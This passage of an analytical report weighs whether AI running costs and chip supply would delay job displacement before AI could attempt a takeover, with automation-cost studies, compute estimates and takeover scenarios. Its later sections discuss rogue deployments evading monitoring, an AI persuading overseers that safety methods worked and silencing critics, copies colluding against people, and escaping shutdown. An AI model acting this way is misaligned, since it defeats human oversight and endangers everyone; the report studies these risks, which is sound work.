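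If Hamilton's curve is right, employers who need AI to succeed nearly every time could rely on it only for much shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. With a constant failure rate, an agent with an eight-hour half-life would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to seven minutes. With k at 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks of up to about 25 seconds. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a figure about 20 times as long, and Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are very uncertain. At 80%, where there is more data, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found horizons four to six times shorter than at 50%.

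### The computer vision study

Integration can determine whether an employer replaces a worker, even when running the AI costs almost nothing. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks American firms could profitably hand over to computer vision (AI that interprets images). They picked 420 suitable tasks, such as inspecting products for defects, from a government database of about 1,000 occupations. In an online survey, people familiar with the tasks said how accurate the work had to be. The researchers then estimated the cost of adapting an existing model to that standard and running it for five years, and compared this with the cost of the workers' time.

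In the study's example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The study's standard estimate for a system was $1.765 million for engineering alone, plus about $243,000 a year for maintenance.

The vision tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay going to all vision tasks. Vision tasks made up only 1.6% of all pay in the businesses studied, so the ones worth automating accounted for about 0.4%. The study priced individual tasks rather than whole roles, and vision tasks took up no more than 30% of any occupation. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, instead gives 23% as the share of roles in which automation would be viable, among those that depend mainly on vision.

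The cost of inference had very little effect on the result. The study put the cost of running a system at no more than $0.40 for each hour of human work, or $800 a year for a full-time worker. Even if data and computing were free and the engineering team were much smaller, the share worth automating would rise only to 49%. Most firms did not have enough of any one task to justify building a system for it. If a single system could do each task for the whole American economy, the share would be 88%.

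The 23% is therefore a poor guide to AI in 2026. Companies now rent general models that millions of others also use, which spreads the cost of development much as the single national system would have. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to carry over between settings more easily than vision models. But they also expected firms to keep paying to adapt language models to specialized knowledge, such as details of their own products, and a small firm still has few tasks over which to spread that cost.

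In a follow-up to the study, Li and colleagues assumed that firms could automate part of a task rather than all of it. Good accuracy is often fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest arrangement is often for AI to do some of the work and people the rest. Under this assumption, firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. Li and colleagues expect people and AI to keep sharing work this way, even in the long run.

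Partial automation can still eliminate jobs. If AI does half of everyone's work, a company can produce the same amount with half the staff, or keep everyone and produce more. In a Fortune opinion piece, *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) describes a business that cut several marketing jobs with $60,000 salaries and hired one person at a far higher salary. This single anecdote doesn't show how common such changes are, but it illustrates how headcount can fall while AI still needs a person to direct it.

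### What companies spent in 2026

Bryan Catanzaro's remark about computing costs at Nvidia has become popular evidence that AI is still more expensive than people. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) first published the remark, which is only about his own deep learning team. Computing is the raw material of that team's work, as steel is for a shipyard, so spending more on it than on employees would not show that AI is an expensive way to replace them.

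Limits on AI spending are better evidence that companies worry about the cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T have capped their employees' use of AI. Uber had used up its annual budget for AI coding tools by April and now allows each employee $1,500 a month for each tool, according to *From "Token Race" to "Token Saving"* (Zhang, 2026, in Chinese). *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo under which the consulting firm Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person each month and charges anything more to project budgets. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit.

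A company's AI bill can rise even when AI costs less than a person for the same task, because use can grow faster than prices fall. If the cost per task falls by 80% and employees give AI 15 times as many tasks, the bill triples. Similarly, Zhang writes that prices per token have kept falling, but companies' bills have tripled as agents call a model many times during each task. Some of the use was also wasteful. Amazon ranked its staff by how much AI they used, then dropped the ranking after it found people using tokens just to climb it.

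Uber's cap would pay for a lot of work if employees used the tokens for tasks that AI does well. At $3.60 an hour, $1,500 buys about 417 hours of human-equivalent work, or two and a half months of one person's time. A company confident of getting that much from each employee's account would have little reason to impose a cap. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that shortly before the cap, a senior Uber executive said AI was not producing clear productivity gains for its cost.

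Most companies spend very little. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, sets the figures for June beside the roughly $16,000 a month that a software engineer earns:

| Businesses in Ramp's data | AI spending per employee per month | Share of an engineer's pay |
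|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by AI spending | $7,500 | 47% |
| Top 10% | $611 | 3.8% |
| Median | $11.38 | 0.07% |

PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* gives almost the same figures for July. Even these figures may overstate how widely American businesses use AI. According to TechInformed, 56% of the firms in Ramp's data were paying for AI in July, while only 22% of firms in a Census Bureau survey that month said they used it. The two measures use different methods.

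At the average American labor cost, a full-time worker costs about $8,200 a month. If the median firm spent 100 times as much on AI, its monthly AI bill per employee would still be less than 15% of that. The price of tokens is therefore unlikely to be the reason such a firm doesn't use more AI. The firm may not have found much that AI can do reliably, or may not have reorganized its work to use it. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, says AI has to become "both cheaper and more predictable at scale".

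Some work has still moved from people to AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Such a shift doesn't necessarily mean that anyone loses a job right away, since the coworker may do something else or the contractor may get fewer commissions. The one in five includes anyone who has moved even one small task this way.

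Hiring data do not show companies replacing staff on a large scale either. Ramp Economics Lab, Ramp's research arm, reports hiring growth of 10.2% at firms with high AI adoption, and 12% for entry-level jobs. This suggests that heavy AI users are not yet operating with fewer people, but it does not show that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing may buy more AI.

### How AI can change the wage it competes with

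The comparison so far treats the wage as fixed, but AI can change it. An essay from Epoch AI considers AI that can do every job a person can. In a standard economic model, output is

Y = A × E^α × K^β

where A is the level of technology, E is the amount of labor, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and α and β are fractions. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is α × A × E^(α−1) × K^β. Since α is less than 1, the wage falls as E grows. If AI can fully replace people, running more copies of it has the same effect as adding workers. With α at 0.6, doubling the amount of labor while everything else stays the same lowers the wage by 24%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 60%.

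Everything else would probably not stay the same. AI could help build factories and invent better technology, which would raise the wage again. The essay's author thinks wages could hold steady or even rise for many years after such AI is widely used. In the long run, though, technology approaches physical limits, and resources such as land and energy become the constraint. The wage could then fall below what a person needs to live on, because AI may need fewer resources to do the same work. People could still find work, but no economic law guarantees that it would pay enough to buy food. The author puts the chance of wages falling this low at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

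Wage parity therefore falls if workers accept less pay when AI starts to compete with them, and AI then has to become even cheaper before employers prefer it. In the formula without checking costs, halving the wage shortens the longest task worth automating by exactly one half-life. More people then keep their jobs, but at half the pay. A researcher who looked only at unemployment would miss this kind of displacement.

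Wages can also rise for the people who remain. Li and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automating the simpler parts of a job leaves work that requires more skill. That work pays more, but people who could do only the simpler parts are less likely to find work. The higher wage then gives employers more reason to automate the rest.

Very expensive AI puts little pressure on wages. A worker cannot ask for much more than an employer would pay for AI that does the same job equally well, so AI that costs $20 an hour in total limits what many workers can earn, while AI that costs $10,000 an hour limits almost nobody. People could therefore look at pay and employment and see no sign that the more expensive AI existed.

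### Cheap AI and low unemployment

By late 2026, AI was far cheaper than people for many software tasks. Yet US unemployment was only 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), though hiring had stalled. If a low price were enough to cause mass displacement, there should have been clear signs of it, at least in software.

The unemployment rate may hide some of the effect. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They attribute the gap to hires that companies never made rather than to layoffs, and mention AI as one possible cause. This fits the weak employment of young workers in exposed occupations. But employment in the rest of the economy grew over the same period, and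 none of these figures shows anything close to displacement across many occupations.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a general explanation. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on its capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In the employer's comparison, F and q often matter more than a. Companies have to work out which tasks to hand over, who is responsible for the results, and how to use the time saved, and cheaper tokens do little to speed this up.

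Their view only partly supports the argument from price. If organizations are slow to change, AI capable of a takeover could well exist before mass displacement, but price would not be the main reason. The delay from reorganizing also overlaps with the delay from price. If companies need five years to reorganize around a new kind of AI and its price takes two years to fall below wages, they can do much of the reorganizing while the price falls, so a lower starting price might bring displacement forward very little.

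Today's slow adoption is only limited evidence about such an AI. Current models fail often enough that people have to check their work, and they rarely do everything a job involves. A system able to outmaneuver governments could presumably learn a company's procedures, check its own work, and take over a whole job without much reorganization. Integration and checking would then cost far less, and the price of running the system would matter more than it does for the AI that companies use now.

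## Counting how many AI workers the chips can run

The supply of chips limits how many workers AI can replace, however little the AI costs. An AI instance can work around the clock, so it supplies as many hours as 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Matching their hours would take roughly 24 million instances, even if each one worked at human speed and never failed, but a takeover attempt might need far fewer.

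### How scarcity raises the price

When chips are scarce, AI can be expensive to hire even if it is cheap to run. Suppose the world's chips can run a million instances of a new model, at a cost of $2 an hour each for hardware and electricity. At $2 an hour, employers would want tens of millions of instances, so the price rises until they want only a million. If there is enough work worth at least $100 an hour to occupy a million instances, the price settles near $100. Employers then have no reason to replace a worker who costs $50 an hour with the AI, even though it costs only $2 an hour to run.

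For an employer, c in the condition c ≤ (1 − r) × w is the market price, which includes this markup. The markup hardly matters to someone who wants only a few instances, because running ten of them continuously at $100 an hour each costs about $8.8 million a year.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Their output depends on how much text the model has to read for each request. The last column below shows the output divided by 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users accept.

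| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second, all chips | Equivalent number of instances |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 (typical of coding agents) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 (long agent sessions) | 500 million | 14 million |

The chips can run far fewer instances when the texts are long, because each instance needs its own record in memory of the text it has read, even though many instances can share one copy of the model. The chips also have to go through that record again for every new token. This affects agents because they read a lot of text. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that much of what agents process is text they have already seen.

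Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as employees at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. This one profession could therefore use more than the chips can supply for long sessions. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. Epoch AI expects this to make the largest models more expensive. Companies would keep them for work that justifies the price, such as coding, while most users would move to smaller models. Anthropic has already reduced how much its customers can use at busy times.

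The demand figures are rough because token counts do not show which models produced the tokens, and small, cheap models may account for much of the growth. Capacity may also be growing faster than Epoch AI estimated in May. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI researcher Jason Li, found in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Growth in raw computing power therefore understates growth in the number of agents the chips can run. Even 4.6-fold is less than half the estimated growth in demand, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes demand as outstripping supply.

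Scarcity could therefore delay displacement even if the AI is cheap to run. But it gives little support to Kokotajlo's picture of an AI that costs $10,000 an hour because each instance needs so much computation. In the example above, the owner of the chips can run a million copies for $2 an hour each, and gives up only the income from renting them out.

### Copies on the chips that trained the model

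The main objection to that picture is that training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, and the developer still has them when training ends. If running the model takes little computation compared with training it, the developer can immediately use those chips to run a very large number of copies. AI capable of a takeover would then never be limited to a few expensive copies.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age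 population. Karnofsky was describing AI that might arrive around 2036, after a training run thousands of times larger than those of 2026.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a lower estimate. He said the computing clusters he expected by about 2027 could run "millions" of instances, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *Counting AGIs*, a post that compares such estimates, also describes one by the researcher Tom Davidson. He calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, and expected the number to rise tenfold with each new generation. He reasoned that a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. If training takes the same number of days, the chips that trained the larger model can therefore run ten times as many copies.

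Anthropic has since given a better idea of how much computation training takes. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers every stage of training. A reply to that post notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

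Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that an instance needs 2 × 10^13 operations per second. Then:

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.16 × 10^19 operations per second

(1.16 × 10^19) ÷ (2 × 10^13) ≈ 580,000 instances

The figure for one instance would fit a model that uses 200 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token and writes 50 tokens a second. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so the model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2 × 10^13 per second.

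At that speed, an instance writes 180,000 tokens an hour. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour. An instance would therefore work at between a fifth and nearly twice the speed of a person. If instances worked at human speed, 580,000 of them running nonstop would work as many hours as about 2.4 million full-time workers.

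The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

- The model may be larger. The same reply to backslashN guesses that recent Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters per token, which would reduce the count to about 260,000.
- Chips are less efficient at running models than at training them, because they spend more of their time moving data. If they reached 40% of their maximum speed in training and 10% when running the model, the count would fall to about 145,000.
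- A person's work may be equivalent to more or fewer tokens. *Counting AGIs* tried rates from 1.16 tokens per second, based on typing speed, to 13.33. Together with two estimates of GPT-4's size, this gave anywhere from 52,000 to 5.9 million human equivalents on the chips that trained it.
- A developer owns many more chips than it uses for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025, the chips OpenAI used to run its models could perform 10^25 operations a day. That is ten times the rate in the calculation, and enough for 5.8 million instances.

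Epoch AI used a different method to estimate how many workers OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to. It compared the number of tokens GPT-5 could produce each day with the number a person would need for a day's work. Its central estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI's capacity has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecast that computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic would roughly quadruple in 2026.

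A developer would also save very little by running only a few copies. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, the rack takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user and about 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens each for 869 users at once. The chips spend most of the time reading Kimi K2.6 from memory, which they have to do however many users share it. Fewer users can share a rack this efficiently when the texts are longer, but anyone who can afford to run one copy of such a model can usually afford dozens more.

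So the objection is strong for models like today's. A developer able to run ten copies could almost certainly run hundreds of thousands, and each would be cheap enough for ordinary work if it were reliable. But the chips from one training run would supply far fewer hours of work than displacement would require. They could match the hours of 2.4 million workers, which is only about 2.4% of the hours American knowledge workers put in.

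The developer could try to get more chips. If each copy earned more than it cost, the profits would pay for more copies, and the developer could outbid companies that used their chips for less valuable work. *Counting AGIs* gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen quickly. Rival developers would want the same chips, and a government might restrict access to its own for security reasons. If the developer could not get more chips quickly, it might have millions of copies while most employers could not get any.

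### Epoch AI's estimate of the world's agents

One developer's chips limit what it can do soon after training, but displacing workers across many occupations depends on chips worldwide. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes an estimate that Epoch AI published in October 2026 of how many agents the world's new chips could run.

The study started with shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Manufacturers cannot produce enough of it, so its supply limits the number of AI chips. The study used the shipments projected for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips companies could build, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once.

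In this study, an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is roughly what this comparison calls an instance, and the definition does not require it to do a person's job.

| Model | Agents running at once | Equivalent in full-time workers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, full range | 30–170 million | 140–720 million |
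| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | about 130–250 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The ranges for frontier models come from Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Even the lowest figure exceeds the 24 million instances needed to match the hours American knowledge workers work. If all this hardware ran agents that could do those jobs reliably, a shortage of chips would not prevent mass displacement of workers in the United States.

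Companies will also use many of the chips for training and research, and delays in building data centers may leave others unused. The count also includes chips that manufacturers had not yet made when the study came out. The number varies even more between models, since the same hardware could run at least 30 times as many DeepSeek agents as Fable 5 agents. A model that needs more computation than Fable 5 could therefore bring the number well below 30 million.

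Li and Bye also estimate that AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of the computing power did paid work at current prices. The top of this range is about twice the bottom, as in the estimate of 30 million to 60 million agents for Fable 5, so the revenue figure appears to be based on that estimate. If it is, a customer pays about $50 for each hour that an agent runs, which is what the average American worker costs per hour. An agent that does more than an hour of human work in that time would still be cheaper than a person.

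AI companies may not find that many customers. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, well below even the lower figure. Li and Bye therefore think a glut of agents is possible, whereas Epoch AI's article in May warned of a shortage. Both could happen if there is plenty of capacity for cheap models but too little for the best ones. A general glut would push prices down towards the cost of running the chips, and more jobs would then reach wage parity.

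### How heavier inference changes the count

All of these numbers hold only if an instance uses about as much computation as current models do. AI capable of a takeover might need much more, particularly if its ability comes from inference scaling. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if a model reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computation whenever it runs, the developer can run only 1% as many copies. The developer could instead run the same number of copies at 1% of the speed, but they would get no more work done.

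The next table applies the same reduction to the developer in the calculation above and to Epoch AI's range for frontier models:

| Computation per instance | Copies on the training chips | Agents on the world's new chips | Equivalent in full-time workers' hours, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 580,000 | 30–170 million | 140–720 million |
| 100 times more | 5,800 | 300,000–1.7 million | 1.4–7.2 million |
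| 10,000 times more | 58 | 3,000–17,000 | 14,000–72,000 |

If each instance needed 100 times more computation, three years' production of the world's AI chips could supply at most about 7% of the hours that American knowledge workers work. Mass displacement would be physically impossible until companies built more chips or made the AI more efficient, however much employers were willing to pay. But the developer could still run 5,800 copies on the chips used for one training run, which is 580 times as many as a takeover attempt would require if it needed only ten.

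The number of copies also shows what Kokotajlo's prices imply. Suppose renting the training chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, costs M dollars. Running N copies on the same chips for the same period also costs M, so if each copy costs h dollars an hour,

N = M ÷ (2,400 × h)

For a training run that uses $1 billion of chip time:

| Cost of one instance per hour | Copies on the training chips |
|---|---|
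| $50 | 8,300 |
| $1,000 | 420 |
| $10,000 | 42 |
| $41,667 (a million dollars a day) | 10 |

An AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run would therefore start out with very few copies, as Kokotajlo imagined. But each copy would use 1/42 of the training chips, almost 14,000 times the share in the calculation for a current model (1/580,000).

Inference scaling may not be able to go that far. Ord cites research in which running a model with ten times more computation improved it as much as training it with three to ten times more, but the gains often leveled off after a few factors of ten. An increase of 14,000 times is more than four factors of ten. METR's agents reached a similar limit in the NanoGPT test, though the limit can be much higher when an AI can check its own work. A hundredfold increase is more plausible than one large enough to produce Kokotajlo's prices.

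If takeover-capable AI costs about as much to run as current models, its developer will have hundreds of thousands of copies from the start, at a price well below most wages. That price would add little or nothing to the gap between when AI could attempt a takeover and when it replaces workers, though a chip shortage could still delay replacement. If the AI needs 100 times more computation, the gap is much wider, because employers would face a far higher price and the AI's total output would be limited to that of a few million workers.

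New chips would gradually relax that limit. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would increase a hundredfold in about three years, even if models became no more efficient to run.

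## Judging whether a few instances could be enough for a takeover

This report has so far assumed N, the number of instances in a takeover attempt. If an attempt needed a million instances running nonstop, it would use as much computing as replacing about 4 million workers with the same AI, and a high price would rule out both. The evidence on N consists of tests on weaker AI, historical comparisons, and scenarios from people who study the risk.

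The number of instances needed may also change during a takeover. AI systems would have to start an attempt, pass the point of no return, and then hold power. Holding power probably takes the most work, because somebody has to keep the power plants and chip factories running.

### Starting an attempt

A few instances can probably start an attempt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected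 the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

A takeover would require far more than a small rogue deployment, and METR did not suggest that these agents could have achieved one. But the result shows that starting a rogue deployment and keeping it running are separate problems. The companies were already running large numbers of agents, so a shortage of copies probably wasn't what kept a rogue deployment fragile.

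### Influencing a few decisions

The case that a few AI instances could be enough is strongest at the point of no return, because some outcomes depend on a few decisions. A head of government has time for only so much advice. If one adviser's recommendations are much better than everyone else's, 100,000 more advisers of the same quality add little. Replacing office workers would take many instances, because every invoice and customer call is a separate piece of work.

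The number of AI instances needed for a military advantage depends on where the advantage comes from. A few instances that plan better than an opponent's generals could make a large difference, because the army they advise already has soldiers and weapons. If the advantage comes from producing more weapons, somebody has to build and run the factories. Kokotajlo suspects that political contests can be decided even faster than wars, and that both can be over before a new technology spreads through an economy.

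By his lowest bar for a takeover, an AI with aims of its own can win without a fight if it "neutralizes the opposition", because its position then improves with time. In 2020 he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts about the danger. If the method meant to make an AI safe has failed, the AI only needs to convince the people in charge that the method worked and that those asking for more safeguards are too worried. Some respected people will presumably believe this already, so the AI can support them.

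This would take very little computing, but it would also achieve less than Kokotajlo's other examples. The AI would gain time, but its developer might still discover the fault or replace the model. The opposition has also grown since 2020. Four leading developers, for example, gave METR access. But the opposition is still fairly weak. METR let companies leave the exercise silently, and it says it held back some unflattering claims, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

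If the persuasion works, the AI keeps getting cheaper while it waits, and it could be cheap enough to replace workers by the time it openly takes control. People would then see job losses before the open takeover, but too late to prevent it.

The number of instances may also be a poor measure of what AI can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reject the idea that AI would need to become a civilization before it could take over. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to the book, they write that AI can be dramatically more capable than any human, so an instance need not be comparable to one person. Speed also matters when each step of a plan depends on the one before. An instance that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do ten weeks of human thinking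 in one week, while ten instances at human speed may have to wait for one another.

### The conquest analogy

Kokotajlo draws his historical examples from European conquest. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Kokotajlo takes this as evidence that a small force can defeat a far larger one without an overwhelming technological advantage, if it is also better at strategy and diplomacy.

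He uses the wider European expansion to make a separate point about timing. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. People outside Europe had therefore lost most of their ability to prevent European dominance about 150 years before anything unusual appeared in the economic data. But the expansion took two centuries and many soldiers, sailors and settlers, so it isn't evidence that a few people would have been enough.

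Cortés won in Mexico with far more than 500 men, which makes the case weaker than it first appears. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of his side. An AI might likewise need few instances if many people fought or worked for it. Those people would not add to its computing bill, but it would still have to win them over.

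Disease also helped Cortés. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico and left the Aztec army in disorder, though it struck Cortés's allies too. Disease does not explain the Portuguese successes around the Indian Ocean in the same period, which Kokotajlo counts as another example. But the Portuguese mostly captured ports and trade routes rather than whole empires.

A few spectacular victories are also weak evidence of how often small forces win. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and admits that other cases might fit AI better. He also takes seriously Christiano's objection to the precedent. After reading more of the history, he said in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

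The analogy also leaves out a weakness that Cortés did not have. An AI at first runs on chips that belong to the people it would have to defeat, and they could switch it off. It would need to keep them from noticing what it is doing or find chips they don't control. The conquests make it more plausible that a small group could exploit divisions among much larger ones, but they don't show how many AI instances this would take.

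### How much computing takeover scenarios use

Many of the best-known arguments that AI could take over involve enormous numbers of copies. Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post that AI would be dangerous even if each copy were only about as capable as a person. Several hundred million copies would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than a thousand to one, and the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. In his view, the danger depends on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with humanity's. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, also on Cold Takes, describes a company that deploys many copies of one model to automate research before the AI seeks to overthrow people.

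These arguments show that large numbers of AIs could be enough for a takeover, but not that they are necessary. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist's review of Karnofsky's argument, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on so many copies. Karnofsky thinks a world with few AIs might be more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI could copy itself and face little competition for computers. Even in that case, the AI would have made many copies of itself before it took over.

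A takeover could involve very few distinct minds and still need millions of instances, since copies of one model may share the same aims. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story about an AI called Sable and gives figures for the computation it uses. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects the relevant passages. Sable's developer tests it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. That comes to 3.2 million GPU-hours and more than a trillion units of thought. If each unit were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. The GPUs do not run 200,000 separate workers, because they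 share memories and whatever they learn. Counting instances would therefore be misleading, since Sable could be called one instance or 200,000.

According to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable later obtains 2,000 GPUs of its own, 1% of the number in the test. It uses them to run a central instance, which coordinates many others that businesses have bought for ordinary work. The public then gets a smaller version, which also serves Sable's aims. Sable therefore uses a large burst of computing at the start, a modest amount that it controls directly, and a very large amount that customers pay for. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction.

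Their online supplement explains why they put little weight on the exact number of instances. If AI became smart enough to take over with a million instances, they expect that at least a million would be running soon afterwards. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, shortly after its release. This expectation is reasonable for AI that costs about as much to run as GPT-5, but less convincing for AI that needs thousands of times more computation, since the supply of chips would then keep the number of instances low for some time.

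Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is at the other extreme. He expects today's language models to be replaced by a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train such an AI and run it at human level and human speed. He thinks this kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and could gain the power to run the world by itself before anyone had put it to work.

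| Scenario | Scale | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's political adviser | One AI at $1 million a day | Gains power through a political faction |
| Sable's test run | 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours | Improves its thinking and forms a plan |
| Sable after its escape | 2,000 GPUs, plus instances that customers run | Gathers resources and influence |
| Karnofsky's human-level AI | Several hundred million copies | Overpowers humanity |
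| Byrnes's new kind of AI | About one gaming GPU per human-level instance | Becomes superhuman before anyone deploys it |

The range is too wide to support a single estimate of N. Only Kokotajlo's adviser both runs as a few instances and is too expensive for ordinary work. Byrnes's AI would need little computing power, so it would be extremely cheap to run. A gaming GPU uses roughly ten cents' worth of electricity an hour. If that AI took over before replacing workers, it would be because it improved so suddenly, not because of its price.

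### Opponents who can buy the same AI

If one political faction can afford an AI at a million dollars a day, its rivals probably can too. Ten instances working towards a takeover might face ten others that advise the opposing side or monitor the first ten. Defenders can also afford many older, cheaper models, and can combine them with people, police forces and armies.

Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that a balance of power would protect people if many companies and governments had AI. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them. Copies of one model might well have the same goals, so a government that bought ten more copies might be adding to the AIs working against it. Kokotajlo thinks even rival AIs could have a common interest in silencing people who want stricter safeguards. He points out that European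 empires kept conquering other peoples while fighting each other.

But Karnofsky's reasoning also counts against a takeover by a few AIs of merely human ability. If the outcome depends on how many people and AIs are on each side, ten such instances would be far too few. They would need to be much better than people at something that could decide the outcome, or to win enough people over to their side. Defenders would also need to know about the threat, so quiet influence would be a greater problem for them than open force.

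Who has access to a model matters as much as its price. The developer has a new model before anyone else, and may be the only one with it for months. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers keep most of their best AI research to themselves, so other people could not buy it. A few instances would have their best chance of a takeover while others lack access to comparable AI.

### When a failed plan gets no second try

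The success rate of a single attempt matters much more for a takeover than for ordinary work. When an AI fails at a work task, the employer can try again or give the work to a person, but after a failed takeover attempt the AI may be shut down, and the people who stopped it will be more careful.

Long plans make a takeover by a few instances difficult. Suppose a plan would take a skilled person 1,000 hours. An AI with a 50% time horizon of 100 hours would complete it about once in 1,000 attempts if the AI were equally likely to fail in each hour. With the declining failure rate that Hamilton found for AI, it would succeed about 6% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time with a constant failure rate, it would need a 50% horizon of about 6,600 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work. These formulas come from tests on software in which no opponents tried to make the AI fail,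 so they may be too optimistic. They may also be too pessimistic about plans that leave room to recover from mistakes.

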